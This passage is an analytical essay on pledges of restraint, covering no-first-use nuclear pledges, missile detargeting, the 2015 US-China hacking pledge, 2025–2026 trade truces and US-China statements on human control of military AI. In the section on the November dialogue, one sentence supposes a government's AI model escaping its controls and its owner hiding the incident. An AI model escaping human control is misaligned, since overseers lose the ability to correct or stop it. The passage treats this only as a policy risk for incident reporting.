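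A breach of a no-first-use pledge would be obvious, so in the inequality *p* × *L* > *G* the chance of detection, *p*, is close to one. The weak point is *L*, the loss from breaking the pledge. A government would probably break it only in a war it feared losing, when the end of mutual restraint would matter much less than defeat. The threat of nuclear retaliation might still deter the government, but that threat exists with or without a pledge.

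In peacetime, a state can rarely see its rival's war plans, so it has to infer from the rival's weapons whether the rival plans to strike first. A state that intends only to retaliate needs forces that can survive an attack, but has less need to keep them ready to launch within minutes.

### Pledges from 1964 to 2003

China made its pledge on 16 October 1964, the day it exploded its first atomic bomb. In the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), it promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances". It also proposed a world summit at which the nuclear powers would promise not to use the weapons against each other or against countries that had none. China's own pledge did not depend on the summit's outcome. Tong Zhao, who studies Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, described China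 in *China and the International Debate on No First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2021) as the only nuclear-armed country with an unconditional pledge.

The Soviet Union followed in June 1982. In *Message from L.I. Brezhnev*, sent to a United Nations session on disarmament, Brezhnev (1982) declared that, with immediate effect, his country would not be the first to use nuclear weapons. He said the world had a right to expect the other nuclear powers to reciprocate, and added that Soviet policy would continue to take their conduct into account, which left him room to abandon the pledge. According to NTI's *Russia's 2000 Military Doctrine*, official Soviet policy since the 1970s had been to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation, so the message mainly gave more publicity to an existing position.

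NATO did not reciprocate the Soviet no-first-use pledge, because it might have needed nuclear weapons to stop a conventional invasion of Western Europe. The Soviet Union had larger conventional forces in Europe, so it was giving up much less than it was asking NATO to give up. It also used the pledge in propaganda that encouraged Western Europeans to demand the removal of US nuclear weapons.

Warsaw Pact archives have since confirmed some of the Western suspicion. The National Security Archive's *Soviets Planned Nuclear First Strike to Preempt West, Documents Show* (2005) describes plans to use nuclear weapons first, supposedly to forestall a NATO strike. But the two documents it cites for these plans date from 1977 and 1978, so they show what the planners were used to before Brezhnev's 1982 message but not whether they changed the plans afterward.

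The evidence for the later years is less direct. After German reunification, the German defense ministry obtained some 25,000 East German documents on Warsaw Pact war planning, according to the Cold War International History Project (1992), which published a translation of the ministry's study. East German files show that the alliance kept rehearsing an offensive, with simulated nuclear strikes, until 1990. The rehearsals alone do not prove that the pledge was false, because planners may include nuclear weapons in an exercise on the assumption that the enemy has already used them. Zhao goes further in *It's Time to Talk About No First Use*, writing that Soviet planners in the 1980s secretly kept options for first use.

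In November 1983, during a NATO exercise that rehearsed nuclear strikes, Soviet commanders in East Germany put fighter-bombers loaded with nuclear bombs on 24-hour alert. Jones and Hoffman, in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, report from US intelligence records that the alert included preparations for immediate use. The commanders may have intended only to retaliate. But airfields so close to the front would have been among NATO's first targets, so the aircraft were most useful if they took off before an attack. Whatever Brezhnev meant by his no-first-use pledge, the Soviet Union still had forces that could strike first.

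Russia dropped the pledge in November 1993 as part of a new military doctrine. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia Drops No-First-Use Pledge on Its Nuclear Weapons* reported how Defense Minister Pavel Grachev explained the change to a small group of journalists. Russia now reserved the right to use nuclear weapons first against a country allied with a nuclear power, even if that country had none of its own. Grachev said that France and the United States had the same policy. He also argued that the Soviet Union had made the promise, and that the Soviet Union and Russia were "two different states".

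The second argument was weak, because Russia had repeated the promise in its own name. Kozin, in *Doctrine Under Dispute*, listed three commitments that the doctrine broke:

- an agreement with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine in December 1991
- a presidential letter to the UN Security Council in January 1992
- a joint declaration with China in December 1992

Vladimir Kozin was then an arms control official in the Russian Foreign Ministry. A May 1992 draft of the doctrine had already moved away from the pledge. Putting the pledge in several documents, some of them agreed with other governments, did not make it noticeably harder to abandon.

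Russia reversed the policy because its conventional forces had declined. This left it in much like NATO's old position, and it adopted a similar policy to the one NATO had held. The Los Angeles Times' *New Hot Air After Old?* dismissed the 1982 promise as "no more than hot air to begin with". That may be too harsh, since the pledge could have reflected Soviet interests at the time, but Russia abandoned it after only eleven years, when those interests had changed.

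Russia made a narrower promise ten months later, on 3 September 1994, when the Chinese and Russian presidents signed a joint statement that neither country would use nuclear weapons first against the other or target strategic missiles at it. The two countries reaffirmed the statement in a 1996 declaration that the United Nations circulated. In 2001 they put both promises into a friendship treaty, whose text the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published. Fink (2021) reported that Presidents Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping had extended the treaty for five years.

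The treaty made the promise legally binding but gave neither side a way to check the other's war plans, though there was some reason to want one. In *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting*, Bruce Blair (1997), a specialist in nuclear command systems at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US Congress that Russian planners increasingly expected to have to use tactical nuclear weapons first in a regional crisis with NATO or China. Russia had made its promise to China two and a half years earlier.

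India tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and formally adopted a no-first-use policy in January 2003. It said it would use nuclear weapons only to retaliate for a nuclear attack on its territory or on its forces anywhere. But it kept the option of nuclear retaliation for a major biological or chemical attack. This exception could be very hard to apply to an outbreak of disease, because the government would first have to establish that the outbreak was an attack and who was responsible. In August 2019 the defense minister, Rajnath Singh, said the policy's future would depend on circumstances.

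These pledges follow the balance of conventional forces fairly closely. India, which has made one, has stronger conventional forces than Pakistan, which has refused to. The Soviet Union made its pledge when its army looked stronger than NATO's, and Russia withdrew it when its army was in decline. A government that expects to be able to defend itself without nuclear weapons has a small *G*, so it gives up little by making the promise. China fits less well, because it was much weaker than either superpower when it made its pledge in 1964. But it had only just tested its first bomb and had no force able to strike first.

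### What China's forces suggest about its pledge

*Chinese Nuclear Policy* (Zhao 2024) reports that for decades China had about 200 nuclear weapons and kept them at a low level of alert. Outside analysts generally believed that it stored most of its warheads separately from its missiles. China would have had to bring the two together before an attack, and US intelligence might have noticed. Separate storage was therefore better evidence of China's intentions than the words of its no-first-use pledge.

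It is much less clear that the pledge kept China's force small. The United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads, so a Chinese first strike on either would have been suicidal. China was also poor and had many other uses for its money. Its leaders may have kept the force small because they believed in no first use, or they may have made the pledge because no other policy was sensible with so few weapons.

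China's arsenal has grown while its no-first-use pledge has stayed the same (Mount 2024), which helps to distinguish between these explanations. US Defense Department estimates of China's warheads rose from the low 200s in 2020 to 500 in 2023, with forecasts of 1,000 by 2030 and 1,500 by 2035. In December 2025 the department put the stockpile in the low 600s and still expected it to pass 1,000 by 2030. China has built fields of missile silos and can now also deliver nuclear weapons from submarines and bombers. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute said in 2024 that China might have begun to keep a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime.

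China's expansion of its nuclear force does not break its no-first-use pledge. A country that intends only to retaliate needs its weapons to survive a surprise attack, and a larger and more varied force is harder to destroy. Chinese planners also have to consider US missile defenses as well as US nuclear weapons. But the expansion shows that a no-first-use policy does not limit the size of an arsenal, even if the pledge may once have helped keep China's force small.

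The move toward a faster response is more troubling. Zhao notes that China may be adopting launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the incoming warheads land. This is consistent with the no-first-use pledge if the warning is correct, but if it is false, China would be using nuclear weapons first while believing it was retaliating. Russia had such a scare in January 1995, when a Norwegian scientific rocket set off an alert that reached the president. Storing warheads away from missiles rules out this mistake, while a state that keeps warheads on its missiles has to rely on its sensors and officers to avoid it.

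US officials also worry about China's accurate regional missiles, which could be useful for limited nuclear strikes on military bases. In 2020 Admiral Charles Richard, who then headed US Strategic Command, said he could "drive a truck through" China's no-first-use policy. Chinese experts have similar doubts about the United States. They see its low-yield tactical weapons as a sign that it wants nuclear weapons it can use. When Joe Biden campaigned for president on reducing the role of nuclear weapons, they questioned whether a US no-first-use declaration would be reliable.

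The Chinese pledge may still influence things outsiders rarely see, such as how missile crews train and what orders their commanders expect. It has also lasted more than sixty years, through several changes of leader and long periods of hostility with both superpowers, but China has not had to choose between keeping it and losing a major war.

### How quickly a missile can be re-aimed

On 14 January 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed in Moscow to stop aiming their strategic missiles at targets by 30 May. In a joint statement, reproduced in the Public Papers of the Presidents (1994), they said they would "direct the detargeting of strategic nuclear missiles under their respective commands". The agreement resembled a pair of unilateral declarations because each president would carry it out by ordering his own forces, without inspection by the other.

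The technical changes were small. The Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting* explains that three of the four US missile systems held no targeting information. The computers of the fourth, the older Minuteman III, needed a constant reference, so the Air Force set them to open ocean. Russia put its missiles on what it called a "zero flight plan". The federation estimated that either country could reverse the change in seconds to minutes.

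Blair described the Russian side more exactly, based on his own research. He reported that the missiles kept their wartime targets in memory and that the General Staff could restore them all in about ten seconds with a single order over a computer network. In *Strategic Detargeting*, published in The Moscow Times, the Russian defense journalist Pavel Felgenhauer suggested that Russian missiles normally received their targets along with the launch signal, in which case Russia had very little to change. On either account, detargeting did nothing to slow a deliberate attack.

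Supporters of the agreement could still argue that it made an accident less dangerous, because a missile without a target would not hit a city. US missiles would indeed fall into the ocean if someone launched them by mistake. But Blair said that a Russian missile launched by accident would automatically return to its main wartime target, which could be in the United States, Britain, France or China. If he was right, the same promise gave the two countries different amounts of safety, but the agreement provided no way to check.

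At a ceremony in Paris in May 1997, Yeltsin announced that Russia would remove the warheads from missiles aimed at NATO countries. The Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* recounts that his aides quickly corrected him, saying Russia would only stop aiming the missiles at those countries. Removing the warheads would have been a serious measure because putting them back takes time and a rival might see it happen.

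The United States wanted a similar statement with China before President Jiang Zemin's visit in October 1997. *U.S. Seeks Pact With China on Targeting Missiles* (Erlanger, 1998) reported that the attempt failed because China also insisted on a mutual no-first-use pledge. In June 1998, both governments wanted results from Clinton's upcoming visit to China, the first by a US president since the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. A CIA estimate that China had about 13 missiles aimed at the United States had also alarmed members of Congress.

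This time China gave way, and on 27 June the two presidents announced that they would not target the strategic nuclear weapons under their control at each other, according to the White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998). Clinton said that the US position on no first use had not changed. According to Diamond's *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda*, he also said that the statement would "completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental launch, show mutual trust and help to offset the nuclear tests that India and Pakistan had just conducted.

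The first of these claims was wrong, since detargeting affects where a missile goes and does not prevent its launch. The other two were political, and the statement was better suited to them. It gave the two governments an agreed result on nuclear weapons at a difficult summit and let them present themselves as responsible powers, despite their large disagreements, a few weeks after the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests.

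Detargeting statements have proved durable. In January 2022 the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France repeated that they did not target their nuclear weapons at one another or at any other state. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month and began to make nuclear threats. A state can retarget its weapons in seconds without anyone noticing, so it has little reason to withdraw these statements, and their durability is poor evidence that they restrained anyone.

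### China's 2024 proposal and the US objections

China proposed a no-first-use treaty to the other four recognized nuclear powers in 1994, without success. It tried again in July 2024 with its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024), in which it invited all five states to negotiate a treaty or issue a political statement. Each state would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against another party "at any time and under any circumstances". The treaty would have no end date and allow no reservations, but a state could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

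The draft did not cover verification, alert levels or where states should keep their warheads. It applied only to first use against other parties to the treaty, which left out US allies such as Japan and South Korea. For countries without nuclear weapons, the parties would only support a separate treaty. The timing was also awkward because China had suspended arms control talks with the United States a few days earlier over US arms sales to Taiwan.

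US governments have rejected no-first-use pledges for decades, and their reasons have changed less than the military balance. In 1998 officials called such pledges meaningless and impossible to verify, and said Asian allies relied on US nuclear protection. Many US policymakers also believe that leaving an adversary unsure about first use deters it better. Some doubt that conventional weapons alone would deter a chemical or biological attack. Barack Obama and Joe Biden were interested in the idea but met resistance from allies. Japan feared that the United States would become less willing to defend it, and that China might feel freer to use its conventional forces.

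In *China and No First Use* (2025), William Alberque, a former director of NATO's arms control center, argues that China uses the proposal to distract from its buildup and avoid transparency about its arsenal. He sees a pattern in the timing, since the 1964 pledge softened criticism of China's first bomb and the 1994 draft came while China was refusing to join the other powers' moratorium on testing. He also objects that a treaty among the five would leave out the other nuclear-armed states, and warns that a US pledge could encourage China to start a war over Taiwan or encourage North Korea to attack South Korea.

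The dates fit his explanation, but a promise can be sincere even if it is well timed and brings good publicity. His warning about Taiwan matters more, but it assumes that Beijing would believe a US pledge, and Chinese experts have said they might not. Allies could still worry about the pledge without knowing whether Beijing believed it. If Japan or South Korea lost confidence in US protection, either might consider building its own nuclear weapons. The pledge would then have seriously harmed US interests while doing little to reassure China.

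Zhao accepts that the United States will not adopt a categorical pledge but argues that it should discuss China's anyway. In an annex to the study by Bidgood and Revill, he suggests asking Beijing how an agreement would prohibit threats of first use and how it would distinguish between using a nuclear weapon, testing one and detonating one as a demonstration during a crisis. He also suggests asking how China would address the fear that a US pledge might encourage it to attack US allies with conventional forces. He cites as a precedent the Soviet test moratorium of 1985, which Reagan refused to join, though he offered joint work on measuring the yield of tests.

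In the earlier article he proposed that experts from both governments agree on what forces, alert practices and doctrine would be consistent with a no-first-use policy. This would address the main weakness of the pledges by letting each side compare the other's promise with things it can partly observe. Some criteria would be uncomfortable for China. If they required warheads to be kept apart from missiles, for example, China might have to reverse or explain recent changes. The criteria would also raise questions about US weapons, which is one reason Beijing might be willing to take part.

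Zhao also suggests a narrower pledge, in which the United States and China would renounce the first use of nuclear weapons in a war over Taiwan, both in or around the island and against each other's territory and forces. The United States would keep its present policy everywhere else. China would also have to clarify whether its existing no-first-use promise covers territory it claims, because some foreign analysts suspect that Beijing thinks it does not. US allies would find a narrow pledge easier to accept than a general one, but it would be no better at preventing a losing side from breaking its promise.

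By 2025, according to Alberque, the other four recognized nuclear powers regarded the Chinese proposal as a nonstarter. China kept promoting it, and in April 2026 the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed it among the papers it had submitted for that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia has had a mutual pledge with China since 1994, but in November 2024 it widened its conditions for using nuclear weapons. Baev (2026) describes an apparent discord between Russia's revised doctrine and China's initiative.

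## Matching US and Chinese statements on cyber theft, trade and AI, 2015–2026

The United States and China have never signed a bilateral arms control treaty, but they often make paired commitments. After the detargeting statement of 1998, they made such commitments on commercial hacking in 2015, on artificial intelligence from 2024, and on trade in 2025 and 2026. Their trade commitments match closely because each government issues detailed orders with an end date. On AI, they have mostly promised to talk. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the two governments gave different accounts of what the leaders had said about AI.

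### The 2015 pledge against commercial hacking

By the early 2010s, US officials and companies were accusing China of hacking on a huge scale to steal trade secrets. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with breaking into the networks of American metal, nuclear and solar companies. China denied the charges and suspended a joint working group on cyber issues. In April 2015 President Barack Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on foreign hackers and on companies that profited from their work. At the end of August, less than four weeks before President Xi Jinping was due in Washington for a state visit, the Washington Post reported that the administration was preparing to use the order against Chinese companies.

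Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, a senior Communist Party security official, to Washington for several days of talks. The Post later reported that Chinese police had also arrested a handful of hackers whom US officials had identified. On 25 September Obama and Xi announced the result, and each government published it in its own list of summit outcomes. Both said that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of intellectual property to give its companies a competitive advantage. They also agreed to respond to each other's requests for help with investigations, hold high-level talks twice a year and set up a hotline.

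The pledge was lopsided because the United States said it did not spy for the benefit of its companies, and so by its own account gave up nothing. China had always denied such spying, so it could make the promise without admitting anything. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage, such as the theft of personal records on more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office. The theft came to light that summer, and US officials blamed it on China.

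Whether the pledge covered a theft depended on the thief's intent. A stolen jet engine design could help an air force or an airliner manufacturer, and an investigator who finds the stolen files may not be able to tell which the thief meant to help. The Biological Weapons Convention has the same difficulty, because the same laboratory work can serve peaceful or hostile purposes. Four days after the announcement, the US intelligence director, James Clapper, told a senator he was not optimistic that the pledge would stop Chinese hacking.

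*Red Line Drawn*, a June 2016 study by the US security company FireEye, found that intrusions had fallen from dozens a month in 2013 to a handful by the spring of 2016. It covered 262 break-ins since early 2013, 182 of them into US networks, by 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China. However, 13 of the groups had remained active against companies in the United States, Europe and Japan since the pledge.

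The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge can't explain all of it. FireEye gave several other possible causes. Xi was reorganizing the armed forces and bringing their hacking units under tighter control. His campaign against corruption also made it riskier for officers to hack for private clients. And US indictments and public reports had made the hacking more embarrassing.

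Alternatively, the hackers may have become harder to detect. FireEye could count only the break-ins it found. Some of the work seems to have moved from the military to China's civilian intelligence service, whose hackers were more careful. One group broke into companies that manage computer systems for other businesses, so a single intrusion could give it access to many victims. Fewer detected break-ins might therefore have meant less theft, or the same amount of theft with less of it detected.

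The US government's public position had changed by 2018. In March the US trade representative cited Chinese hacking among the reasons for new tariffs. In November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was well beyond the bounds of the 2015 agreement. The next month the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with hacking dozens of companies in association with China's civilian intelligence service. The deputy attorney general, Rod Rosenstein, said this violated China's commitment. China denied the accusation. According to the indictment, since about 2014 the group had been attacking companies that manage other firms' systems, so some of the hacking apparently continued without a break after the pledge.

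The threat of sanctions probably did more to curb hacking than the promise itself. In the inequality *p* × *L* > *G*, the threat raised *L*, the loss from being caught, at a time when Xi wanted a successful visit. This effect weakened once the United States was imposing broad tariffs on China anyway, because China then had less to gain from restraint. But the pledge remained useful because both governments had published the same promise. Rosenstein could accuse China of breaking its own word, whereas before 2015 US officials could complain only that it was breaking an American rule.

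### Trade orders with matching end dates

The trade truce works differently. At talks in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025, the United States agreed to keep a 24 percent additional tariff on Chinese goods suspended for a year, and China agreed to adjust its countermeasures, according to Ma's article in the state-run Global Times, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, a few days later. Each government then carried out its side of the deal through its own agencies and laws. The main suspensions ran until 10 November 2026.

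In September 2026 the two sides agreed to extend the arrangement by two months, to 10 January 2027, but they still had to issue new orders before the old ones expired. Senior officials held a video call on 6 November, and the US trade representative published extensions the same day. China published its own on 9 November, one day before the deadline. gCaptain's *China Extends US Trade Truce by Two Months* (2026) lists the Chinese measures, and Ma describes both sets.

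| Field | What the United States extended | What China extended |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | 178 exclusions from tariffs on Chinese goods | Suspension of a 24 percent additional tariff on US goods, with a 10 percent tariff still in place |
| Shipping | Suspension of measures against China's maritime, logistics and shipbuilding industries | Suspension of special port fees on US-linked ships and of an investigation into shipping supply chains |
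| Export controls and blacklists | Suspension of a rule that extended export controls to affiliates of listed companies | Waivers for certain critical minerals, and suspension of measures against 16 US entities on one list and 11 on another |

The US suspension on shipping ends at 11:59 p.m. in Washington on 9 January, which is 12:59 p.m. on 10 January in Beijing. China's two-month tariff suspension began at 1:01 p.m. Beijing time on 10 November, so it ends about two minutes later.

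The statements match less closely in content than in timing. US courts had by then struck down the emergency tariffs that China's tariffs were meant to answer, so the two sides were no longer suspending equivalent tariffs. China kept its 24 percent tariff suspended instead of abolishing it. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of 24 pct additional tariff on U.S. goods* (2026) reported that this was because the United States had said repeatedly that it would replace the lost tariffs under another law, and China would adjust its own in response. Suspension makes that adjustment easier because the government can restore the tariff by letting the suspension lapse.

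Some of the Chinese relief is also conditional. Exporters who want to sell sensitive goods to the 16 US entities must still apply to the commerce ministry, which has promised to approve applications that meet its requirements. On the US side, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told his Chinese counterpart in the video call that further progress depended on concrete results, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends China Tariff Exclusions as Bessent Seeks Busan Results* (2026).

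The truce has stayed narrow. On 16 November, a week after the extensions, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. The truce's orders did not cover these chips, and the truce continued. The two governments have also been slower to make new concessions than to extend old ones. In September they announced tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, but they had not finalized the cuts by the time Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

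These orders are easy to monitor. If a government charges a tariff or a port fee that it has promised to suspend, importers and shipping companies find out at once and complain. So *p* is close to one, and the other side can respond within days by reinstating a measure of its own. Neither is true of a promise about what a military laboratory will do with AI.

### Human control over nuclear weapons, 2024

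The first US–Chinese statements on military AI were brief. In Lima on 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Each government reported this in its own readout, in very similar words.

The Lima statement brought in China, which had not joined the commitment on human control that the United States, Britain and France made in 2022. Neither side gave up much, because no government has shown any wish to let a computer decide on a nuclear strike. *G*, the gain from breaking the promise, was therefore already small.

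The statement also did not define where the decision begins. An officer might make the final choice after AI had identified an incoming attack, estimated how much time was left and recommended a response. Biden and Xi did not discuss in public whether this would count as human control. As with detargeting, neither country can inspect the other's command systems to see whether AI is used this way.

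US and Chinese officials held their first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They did not meet for a second round before Biden left office, two months after the Lima meeting, and the two governments later had to set up a dialogue again.

### From Beijing to Washington in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. The summit's clearest institutional results were economic. It chartered a Board of Trade, through which the two governments would manage trade in less sensitive goods, and a Board of Investment, where they would discuss investment. Both governments announced in September that they were establishing an AI dialogue, though later accounts can give the impression that the summit set it up.

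The preparatory work was done in the trade talks. On 21 September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two economic teams had discussed AI. The two governments had put off the specifics until November, according to a person involved on the Chinese side of the negotiations cited in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster.

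At the White House on 24 September, Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue to talk about AI and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Neither leader came closer than this to discussing AI and weapons programs that month, and Xi was more likely thinking of criminals and terrorists than of his own government.

The two governments then published separate lists of results within hours of each other. The US list is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times quotes its main passages in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

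| Subject | US fact sheet | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| The new dialogue | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits | An "AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Tariffs on $30 billion of goods each way | Consensus on recommendations for better treatment | "An arrangement" for a reciprocal reduction |
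| Iran | Can never have a nuclear weapon | Should honor its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons |
| US coal | China plans to buy at least 10 million metric tons a year in 2027 and 2028 | Not mentioned |

The passages on AI are so alike that officials must have agreed on the wording beforehand. The passages on Iran and tariffs differ more. On Iran, the Chinese wording rests on a promise that Iran had already made, while the American wording sounds like a demand. The governments evidently chose to coordinate closely on some topics and let their wording differ on others.

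"Super intelligence" and "AI" plainly mean the same technology to both governments, and the difference is branding. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound fake, and he wants US documents to use his term. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House also said Xi had agreed to the new term. But the Chinese list used "AI" throughout, as did China's account of what Xi said in Shenzhen two months later. Either Xi never agreed, or he agreed only that Americans could use the term. The case is trivial, but it is a good reason to be careful when one government announces what the other has accepted.

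In their AI passages, the two governments promised to exchange views and set up a channel, but neither said it would refrain from building or using anything. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) observed that the meeting launched the dialogue but left technology competition unresolved. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead.

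### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Expectations rose before the next meeting, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China would compete on AI but had to work together to reduce its risks (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). He expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

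Trump and Xi met on 19 November. China published its readout that evening, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent, who had been on the trip, gave CNBC his account the next day, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported it.

| Point | Bessent's account, 20 November | China's readout, 19 November |
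|---|---|---|
| Status | A cabinet member's answers in an interview | An official written report |
| Who took the position | Trump and Xi "agreed" | Xi "said" |
| What it applies to | Military decisions that use AI | AI in general |
| What it requires | Humans "always be involved", and AI not autonomous in "major military actions" | AI "always remains under human control" |
| What happens next | Nothing specified | More communication and coordination on safety risks |

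The two accounts are compatible, since if AI always remained under human control, humans would presumably also control its use in war. Xi may have accepted Bessent's version in person, and Chinese officials may then have preferred to publish something vaguer. Or Xi may have made a general remark that Bessent heard, or chose to present, as agreement to something more precise.

The wording of the readout slightly favors the second explanation. Chinese officials reported one new agreement from the meeting, to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". They put AI among Xi's own remarks, and the comments they attributed to Trump covered the general relationship and Taiwan but not AI. The omission is weak evidence, though, since governments leave things out of readouts for many reasons.

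Trump's account was closer to the Chinese version. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported him as saying that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. This was warmer than his September remarks, but he did not mention military decisions.

Bessent's own statements also differ in scope. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI. He then referred to "major military actions", and later said that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. A drone that selects and attacks a single vehicle would fall under the first version but probably not the other two. The last version would also let a commander approve an operation and leave every later choice to software, which the first would not.

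"Involved" is also weaker than "in control". An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by a computer is involved but may have little control. The Chinese phrase, by contrast, is too broad, because it covers all AI and leaves unclear what control would mean for a weapon, a factory or a chatbot. The 2024 statement on the decision to use nuclear weapons was narrower and clearer than either account, but neither China's readout nor the three-power declaration of the same day repeated it.

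Neither government could easily hold the other to this arrangement. If a Chinese weapon attacked without human approval, the US government could quote the commitment that Bessent described, but Beijing could answer that it had never published one. US officials didn't have this problem over hacking in 2018, because China had included the promise in its own list. China has a similar problem with the US commitment. Bessent's remarks are on record, but a later administration could call them a loose summary by an official who was not in charge of the armed forces.

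China does not appear to have confirmed Bessent's account since. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

### The Declaration toward Peace

The two governments could have avoided the problem by publishing one text, as they did on other subjects the same day. President Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for an unprecedented three-way summit, and they issued a joint statement. The full text is in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which came out within minutes of China's readout. It has four points:

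- The three countries committed themselves to reforming the United Nations.
- They plan to produce and supply more refined petroleum products.
- They said that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction.
- They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation.

All three leaders indisputably accepted these sentences, but a government could be caught breaking very little in them. The leaders gave no quantities for the fuel and no date for the nuclear dialogue, and they did not mention the wars in Ukraine or Iran. China has consistently refused to negotiate three-way cuts while its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries' arsenals. Putin acknowledged afterward that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. Daryl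 Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but said that much more than rhetoric was needed.

The declaration does not mention AI. This doesn't show that China refused to sign a text on AI, because Russia would also have had to agree and the three governments may never have discussed one. But the declaration does show that the leaders could reach written agreement in Shenzhen when they wanted to. If Trump and Xi shared a clear position on the role of humans in military decisions, they could have recorded it in one sentence of a joint text, or published the same sentence separately, as the US and China did in 2015.

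The declaration is clear about who agreed but vague about what they will do. In the Shenzhen remarks on AI, Bessent's account of what the two countries should avoid is fairly specific, at least in outline, but China has not publicly said that it agreed.

### The November dialogue

The AI dialogue promised for November was supposed to fill in the details. The commentary by Yuyuan Tantian suggested that the two sides first define a major risk and decide what model behavior counts as a serious loss of control. They would also have to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what would happen if one side failed to report. The commentary also proposed bringing other countries into the discussion.

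A channel with no agreed threshold is easy to leave unused. A government whose AI model has escaped its controls may be reluctant to tell its main rival, and if the two governments haven't defined an incident, it can decide that this one doesn't qualify. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that no public statement said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

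By early December neither government appeared to have announced holding the dialogue. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the leaders' meeting may have been the exchange that both governments had promised, which is how the Korea Times had interpreted the September wording. But on 24 November, five days after the leaders' meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month.

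Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The tariff and shipping orders would expire on 10 January, which gave their governments a firm reason to settle the trade questions at the summit or soon afterward. Neither country faced a comparable consequence if the AI dialogue was delayed until the new year.

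## Speed, durability and reversibility compared across the cases

Some pledges of restraint have lasted less than two years, and others more than half a century. The comparison below covers thirteen pledges, with durations counted to December 2026. The three recent ones are Russia's 2019 moratorium on deploying ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, a 2022 US pledge not to destroy satellites in missile tests, and Russia's offer to keep to the New START limits after that treaty expired.

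| Pledge | From proposal or decision to announcement | Time to a match | Physical change | What the rival could see | Time kept | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test halt, 1958 | One day after the scientists' report, on the US side | Seven months until all three states had stopped | None | Large explosions, but not preparations | Almost 3 years | Soviet tests resumed with a day's notice |
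| Fissile material cuts, 1964 | Six weeks | Same day | Slower production | One closed US reactor; Soviet output only roughly | Unknown on the Soviet side | No clear end; both sides later stopped production |
| Chinese no-first-use pledge, 1964 | Unknown | None from the United States; Russia after 30 years, toward China only | None | Perhaps warheads moving to missiles | 62 years | Still in force |
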